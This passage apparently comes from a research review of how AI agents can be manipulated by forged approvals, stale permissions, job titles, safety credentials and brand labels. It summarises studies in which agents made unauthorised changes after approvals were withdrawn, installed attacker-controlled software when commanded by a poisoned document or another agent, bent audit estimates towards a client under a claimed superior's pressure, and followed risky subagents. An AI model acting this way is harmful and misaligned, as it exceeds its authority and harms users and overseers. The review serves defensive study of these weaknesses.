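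Ghosh's protocol accepted 10 of the 712 false messages in a benchmark that Ghosh also built, which is likely to favour it. The basic version of A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, accepted all 712. In each of the ten failures, the evidence recorded something that had been true but no longer was, such as a software test that passed before a later change made it fail. The protocol also assumes that the service that signs the records is honest, so it requires trust in that service instead of in the agent.

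### Approvals that no longer apply

An approval can also expire or change between the check and the action. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 patched security flaws in three agent products. In 12, the approval didn't cover what the product did. In the other five, the product kept relying on an approval after a relevant fact had changed, for instance because someone had rewritten the approved script.

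Santos-Grueiro then withdrew approvals or altered their conditions while agents were working. The agents' instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed an unauthorised change in 30 of 36 runs without notice and in none with a factual notice. The number of runs with an unauthorised change fell from 34 to 10 for Gemma and from 26 to 15 for Qwen. In 12 of Qwen's 15 remaining cases, the model had sent the final request together with the preparation, before any notice could arrive.

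Good judgment can't help an agent that doesn't know an approval is no longer valid. A tool for looking up the current status helps only if the agent uses it. With the tool, Sonnet checked the status after the change in 12 of 36 runs, and its unauthorised changes fell only from 30 to 22.

In a test with separate approval and ticket services, a second permission check just before the action still allowed changes when the approver withdrew permission immediately after the check. No such changes went through when the approval service reserved permission for that exact change and the ticket service used up the reservation in the same operation that made the change. For a payment, this would mean reserving permission for the particular transfer and using it up in the same operation that moves the money.

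### Which models could take part

Zhu and colleagues included a model's results only if it passed checks called validity gates. Some checks were technical, such as whether its answers had the right format. Others required the model to behave as expected on control tasks.

In the test of the authority cut, Claude and Nemotron gave correctly formatted answers in the pilot but failed the behavioural controls, and only Llama qualified. The researchers acknowledge that the qualification rule mixed technical validity with expected behaviour and excluded some well-formed but cautious responses. A model could fail for requesting confirmation despite a valid proof, although this caution is relevant to how often an attack would succeed.

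The tool check's logic holds despite the selection, because the check applies the same rules to any model's request. But the 100% success rate of false claims with valid proofs was measured for Llama in this test and shouldn't be generalized to other agents. Claude chose to act in only 40% of such cases when one signature was enough. However, the two figures come from different experiments, and Claude's covers requests rather than completed actions.

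Llama's behaviour also varied widely between experiments. It acted on 98.3% of unsigned false claims, requested 54.2% of actions with invalid proofs, and requested no actions below the authority cut, so the last result can't be its normal refusal rate. Differences in tasks and instructions evidently matter as much as the choice of model.

The comparison of cues has results for only three models, not including GPT-5.4. The researchers also attempted an experiment that combined relays, approvals and tool checks in one workflow, but they excluded its results because the relays' messages failed a format check. The effects of a forged cue passing through a complete payment system therefore remain untested in this work.

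## Peer position, job titles, credentials and brand names as cues

The payment experiments varied the evidence that someone had approved an action. A sender can also gain influence from its position or label, for example as another agent in the same system, a senior colleague, a certified product or a model from a particular company. Five experiments tested such cues, but they measured different outcomes, from running a harmful command to changing a quiz answer, so their percentages can't be compared directly.

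### The same command from a user, a document and another agent

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tried to make agents install software that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. They tested 18 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each with access to a command line. The instruction to install the software came from the user, a document the agent retrieved, or another agent. An attack counted as successful only if the software ran and connected to the attacker's machine.

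| Source of the command | Vulnerable models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| User | 17 of 18 | 94.4% |
| Retrieved document | 15 of 18 | 83.3% |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 | 100% |

The researchers conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy. The table is weak evidence for this because the researchers counted a model as vulnerable if at least one of six prompts worked. If each prompt had an independent 25% chance of success, about 82% of models would count as vulnerable. A 50% chance would give 98%, so large differences in susceptibility can produce much smaller differences near the top of the scale.

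The whole gap between documents and agents comes from three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4, which resisted the command in a document but ran it when it came from another agent. No model did the reverse. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time.

The results for single prompts support the researchers better. The most effective prompt from another agent worked on all 18 models, while no prompt in a document worked on more than 14 (77.8%), so the gap between the two channels for that prompt was at least 22 percentage points. The prompt's average success rate over all three channels was 85.2%, which implies 28 successes in 36 tests when the command came from a user or a document.

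But the system prompt changed along with the channel, although Lupinacci and colleagues argue that they isolated trust between agents because the agents had the same internal structure in every test. In the first test, the system prompt included a note that users' requests could contain commands. In the second, the note also covered documents. In the third, the prompt included a statement that other agents would call on the agent to complete specific operations.

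This last instruction gives the calling agent a right to assign work, so in the terms used here that agent was something like an operator or a user, not a peer. The recipient was right to accept ordinary tasks from it but wrong to run an obviously harmful command, which it should have refused from anyone.

The request may also have changed before it reached the recipient. The calling agent read the poisoned document and then passed on the command in its own message, which the paper doesn't reproduce. The prompts in the document used tricks that a model might recognize, such as capital letters, numbers in place of letters and an order to ignore prior knowledge. If the calling agent left these out, the recipient received a cleaner request than the models in the other two tests. A fair comparison would deliver identical text through each channel under the same system prompt.

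Some of the compliance had little to do with trust in the source. When the command came from a user, five of the 17 vulnerable models recognized that it was malicious and ran it anyway. The attacks through documents and agents were hard for a user to notice because every compromised system still answered the user's question correctly.

### Job titles in an otherwise fixed message

Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, ran a much closer comparison, changing only the sender's role and keeping most of the message the same. The model acts as a senior associate in an audit firm and estimates a figure in a fictional manufacturer's accounts, such as the allowance for customers who won't pay. It then receives a message saying that someone considers the estimate too high or too low. The message explicitly provides no new evidence and asks the model to reconsider.

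The person who disagrees is the engagement partner (the auditor's superior), a fellow senior associate, a senior associate from another firm who is conducting an external quality review, or the client's chief financial officer (CFO). The neutral control is a prompt for the model to confirm or revise its estimate, with no mention of disagreement. Wang tested eight models in twelve settings, some with different amounts of reasoning, for a total of 9,050 challenges and controls.

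The model has no tools, so the outcome is a judgment. Wang measured the change in the estimate as a percentage of the gap between the client's recorded figure and the audit team's expectation. Negative changes are towards the client's figure. Each cell below gives the average change after "too high", then after "too low". The control column gives the average size of the change, regardless of direction.

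| Model | Control | Partner | Fellow associate | External reviewer | Client's CFO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 0 / +8 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 | −4 / +10 | −4 / +5 | −1 / +3 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 | −20 / +30 | −1 / 0 | −2 / +3 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6 | −32 / +30 | −14 / +13 | −20 / +17 | −12 / +4 |
| Gemma 4 31B, no reasoning | 0 | −52 / +39 | −17 / +29 | −45 / +43 | 0 / +2 |
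| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 1 | −59 / +77 | −18 / +50 | −57 / +59 | +3 / +71 |

The job title alone can have a large effect. Sonnet changed its estimate in 75% of trials when the partner called it too high and in every trial when the partner called it too low. When the fellow associate did so, Sonnet changed it in 6% and 0% of trials. The partner moved the estimate significantly more than the CFO did in ten of the twelve settings, or eight after correcting for the twelve comparisons.

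Rank doesn't explain the whole pattern. The external reviewer is no more senior than the fellow associate and works for a different firm, yet never had significantly less influence than the associate, and had more on Gemma. Wang suggests that the models distinguish between people with and without a stake in the result. That fits the CFO, whose company is under audit. But the CFO is both the only interested party and the only person who isn't an auditor, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The external reviewer is also described as having a formal reviewing function, which may explain the extra influence on Gemma.

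A superior's comment is a legitimate reason for an auditor to recheck an estimate. But under the auditing standards, an opinion isn't evidence about the balance, so it shouldn't change the figure. The model can't check who sent the message, so anyone able to write "engagement partner" could get the same revision. A reader of the audit file might not notice, because most explanations for revised estimates cite the accounts and don't mention the person who disagreed.

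Almost all of the changes by the GPT-6 models and Opus were towards the more cautious figure, whichever colleague challenged them. This resembles the exception in Claude's constitution for requests that would make the model more careful. Sonnet, Haiku and Gemma also moved towards the client's figure when the partner asked, which is the more worrying error in an audit.

#### Adding a promise of promotion

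In another version, the partner adds that the model is the front runner for promotion, or the CFO mentions a job opening at the client. These hints made the models less compliant. Compared with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, they reduced movement in the requested direction by an average of 5.8 points. The share of trials in which the model escalated the matter also rose by 41 percentage points.

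The irrelevant sentence, which mentioned a meeting time and a room booking, reduced Sonnet's average movement toward the partner from 25 to 10 points. With the hint of promotion, the average was 2 points. Without the irrelevant sentence as a control, the hint would have seemed to account for the full 23-point drop. Neutral metadata caused a similar problem in the payment experiment, but there it made Nemotron more willing to act.

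### Safety credentials and wrong answers

A credential describes the sender's quality, while a job title describes its place in an organisation. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested whether a safety credential makes a model more likely to adopt other agents' mistakes. They used twelve open models (3 to 72 billion parameters) from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 families and nine sets of multiple-choice questions.

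Each model first answered a question alone. If it was right, it received the question again in a new conversation, along with answers that the researchers had written in advance and attributed to seven other participants. All seven chose the same wrong option. When the participants had no labels, the models switched to the wrong answer in 13.3% of cases. The researchers then described the participants as safety-audited or unaudited agents, or as safety-aligned or unaligned systems. The table averages the results for these two kinds of credential.

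| What the researchers told the model about itself | Wrong answers adopted from participants with the credential | From participants without it |
|---|---|---|
| It has the credential | 23.5% | 2.9% |
| Nothing | 19.6% | 6.2% |
| It lacks the credential | 18.9% | 11.8% |

The largest increase, from 13.3% to 23.5%, occurred when the participants had a credential and the model was told that it belonged to the same group. When the researchers told the model nothing about itself, the rate was 19.6%, so the credential alone added about 6 points and shared group membership added about 4 more.

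The 13.3% baseline isn't a perfect control either, because it has no labels. Comparing audited with unaudited agents would keep the format constant, but "unaudited" is itself a warning. The 13.4-point gap between the two labels when the model's own status is unstated therefore includes both added trust in audited agents and added distrust of unaudited ones.

Even a meaningless label affected the model's answers. When assigned to "Group Blue", the model adopted 16.4% of wrong answers from other blue participants and 4.2% from green ones. Brand names had a similar effect. A majority from the model's own family persuaded it 16.4% of the time, compared with 6.9% for a majority labelled GPT. Much of the apparent deference to credentials may therefore be a response to shared group membership.

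The labels also changed how the models treated a correct answer. In one version, six participants with the credential gave the wrong answer and one without it gave the right answer. When the model's own status was unstated, this raised the rate of wrong answers from 19.6% to 28.6%. When the lone correct participant had the credential, the rate was 16.8%, slightly below the original 19.6%. A false credential could make a model less likely to accept a correction, at least among the models tested.

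The credential tests allowed no written reasoning. In the tests with group labels, asking the model to reason first cut the baseline from 13.3% to 6.7% and removed most of the labels' influence. Reasoning had the opposite effect with forged chat templates on Qwen3-8B, where it made the split-marker version more effective. Reasoning can help a model solve a quiz question for itself, but in an agent it may also help the model work out what the sender of a forged message wants.

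### Agreeing with a peer and carrying out its request

Soffer and colleagues treat any shift to the wrong answer as a failure, which it was under their study's design. But a model that gives some weight to other people's answers isn't necessarily deferring to authority, because those answers are evidence about a fact.

In an invented example, a model is 70% sure of its answer to a question with two options. Seven other agents, each right 60% of the time, independently choose the other option. By Bayes' rule, the odds on the model's own answer fall from 70:30 to 70 × 0.4⁷ : 30 × 0.6⁷, or a probability of about 12%, so it should change its answer. If the seven are copies that always make the same mistakes, they count as one agent, and the probability is still 61%. If that one agent had a credential that reliably indicated 70% accuracy, the probability would be 50%.

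The tests on quiz questions can't easily separate such reasoning from blind conformity. The models conformed most on the tasks that other models found hardest, as one would expect if they were using the group's answer to settle their own uncertainty. A correct first answer doesn't prove that the model was confident, because some correct multiple-choice answers are guesses.

As with the relayed payment claims, neither agreement among seven agents nor a safety audit authorizes a payment. An agent that makes the payment because an audited peer requested it has confused the peer's reliability with a right to give instructions. It doesn't make that mistake by adopting the same peer's answer to a science question.

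Getting an agent to carry out an action is also harder than getting it to change an answer, because the agent has to choose a tool, supply the details and get past any training against harmful actions. Experiments that measure only changed answers don't test these steps. A 10-point increase in agreement could therefore come with no increase in unauthorised actions, or with a larger one if the action depends entirely on the answer. The experiments on credentials and job titles don't show which of these happens.

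### Strong and weak authority behind a social norm

YS (2026) reports in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* that the strength of the stated authority made no significant difference. The experiment simulates group discussions of 100 policies, such as requiring people to work in the office five days a week. In each group of 20 agents, 16 are instructed to oppose the policy privately and 4 genuinely support it. The authority behind the policy has five levels, ranging from a weak peer signal to an order from the top.

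YS counted private opponents as conforming if their public statements were supportive or neutral. Across eight models, average conformity rates ranged from 64.2% for GPT-4o-mini to 93.7% for Kimi-K2.7. A weak peer signal produced about as much conformity as a formal order.

This null result doesn't show that authority is irrelevant. The prompt told private opponents that they wanted to fit in and not be difficult, and gave them a reason to think they were in the minority. Both push towards conformity whatever the level of authority. When YS removed them, conformity fell but remained between 52% and 92%, depending on the model. Five of the eight models had conformity rates of at least 86.9% in the main experiment, so a stronger authority had little room to raise them.

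Each of the five levels also had its own 20 scenarios, two from each of ten subjects, so the policy changed along with the authority. Social and workplace topics produced more conformity than political ones. Spreading the levels evenly across subjects helps control for this, but a return to the office and a rule about overtime could still get different reactions for reasons unrelated to who endorsed them. Even the lowest level included some social endorsement, so the experiment has no baseline without authority.

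The scoring also adds noise. Software looked for words such as "oppose" and "reasonable" and treated statements with no listed word as neutral, which counted as conformity. Human readers agreed with the software in 82% of cases. A keyword score may be good enough to show that most agents stayed quiet, but it could miss a small effect of authority.

YS also had one speaker openly criticize the policy and ask whether anyone else felt the same. In most groups, opposition didn't rise much afterward. A large rise occurred in none of Kimi-K2.7's 100 discussions and in 48 of GPT-4o's. This result and the credential study's result with a lone correct participant suggest that adding one honest agent to a group is an unreliable defence, although a public discussion and a quiz are very different tasks.

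### Brand names and the choice of adviser

In the last of the five experiments, the label affects which agent gets the work. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies orchestrators, agents that divide a task among subagents and decide how to use the results. Its benchmark, TrustFork, contains 1,890 tasks. In each task, an orchestrator has four subagents, one with a risky goal and three that work in the user's interest.

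The orchestrator sees a list of subagents, which can show each one's model name, its performance tier or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's own model family. These labels can be true, false or hidden. The researchers tested eight orchestrators, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi-K3, in 27,826 valid runs across three software environments.

In one example, a user asks for more disk space, and the installed cleaning script would delete every cache directory. The model family labels are reversed, so an outside model appears to belong to the orchestrator's own family. The orchestrator gives that model the job, and it runs the script. The subagent that does belong to the family only inspects the script, and another subagent checks the work after the files are gone.

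Swapping the family labels nearly tripled how often the orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's response, so the rate with true labels must have been no more than about a third. Consulting a risky subagent isn't yet a harmful act, and in the tasks that required the orchestrator to consult all four subagents, the label could hardly have affected whether it did.

When another subagent contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator acted on the risky response anyway in 72.0% of cases, averaged over the 16 combinations of model and software. When it had consulted all four subagents, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%. These rates don't isolate the effect of the label, because an orchestrator might ignore a contradiction for other reasons, such as the order in which the responses arrived.

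The 72.0% also applies to a small part of the benchmark. Mao and colleagues count 760 runs, under 3% of the total, in which a risky subagent kept its authority after a contradiction. Following the risky subagent didn't always lead to harm. Kimi-K3 followed it in 92.0% of contradicted cases but had the lowest final-harm score of all the systems.

It is also uncertain how much of the near-tripling comes from the label itself. The benchmark can change a label without changing the model behind it, which would be a matched comparison. But in the three pairs of examples that the researchers describe in detail, the group of subagents changes too. In the original version of the family-label pair, the orchestrator has four models from different families, and the risky one only reviews a backup program. In the altered version, all four subagents are copies of one model from the orchestrator's own family,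 labeled as outside it. A different subagent is now the risky one, and it gets to install the program.

All four subagents had the same label, so it can't explain why the orchestrator picked the risky one. This example also points in the opposite direction from the disk-cleaning case, where a subagent gained authority by appearing to belong to the orchestrator's family. The clearest evidence that the labels have an effect is that hiding them helped most consistently of the three defences the researchers tried. Soffer and colleagues' brand-name result also makes a preference for the same family plausible, since their scripted answers stayed the same when the label changed.

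The relationship between the agents is the reverse of that in the first experiment. A subagent has no right to instruct its orchestrator, and its brand name doesn't give it one. The orchestrator may reasonably use a brand as a rough guide to competence, as a manager might when choosing a contractor, but it makes a mistake if it relies on the brand instead of inspecting the work.

### Do the tasks and baselines explain the conflicting results?

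Different baselines explain much of the apparent conflict over whether authority matters. In the tests of job titles and credentials, the models rarely changed their answers without the cue, which left room for an increase, and both tests found an effect. In the simulated discussions, conformity was already close to its maximum. The credential multiplied the odds of adopting a wrong answer by about 1.6. If conformity in a discussion were already 85%, the same increase in odds would raise it only to 90%, and a comparison between different policies could easily miss so small a change.

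Baselines of 0% or 100% similarly limited the tests of the self-described verification coordinator and of peer precedent in coding tasks.

Differences in the task also matter. The audit prompt didn't forbid the model from revising its estimate, so a superior's disagreement could change it. A claimed title may have much less effect when a system prompt clearly prohibits the action. In the discussions, the authority had endorsed a policy but wasn't present to challenge anyone's answer, which is weaker pressure than a direct request.

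Neither explanation accounts for the differences between models in the audit study, since all received the same messages and most barely changed their estimates under the control. The fellow associate had no effect on GPT-6 Astra but moved Gemma's estimate by 17 to 50 points. Sonnet responded to the partner far more than Opus did, although both come from Anthropic and ran with the same reasoning setting. Those differences must come from the models themselves, and neither model size nor amount of reasoning predicted them.

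The cues also imply different things. "Engagement partner" implies a right to review the work, "safety-audited" implies reliability, and a family name mainly implies similarity. An agent could reasonably respond to one and ignore another, so finding no effect of rank wouldn't contradict finding a strong effect of brand.
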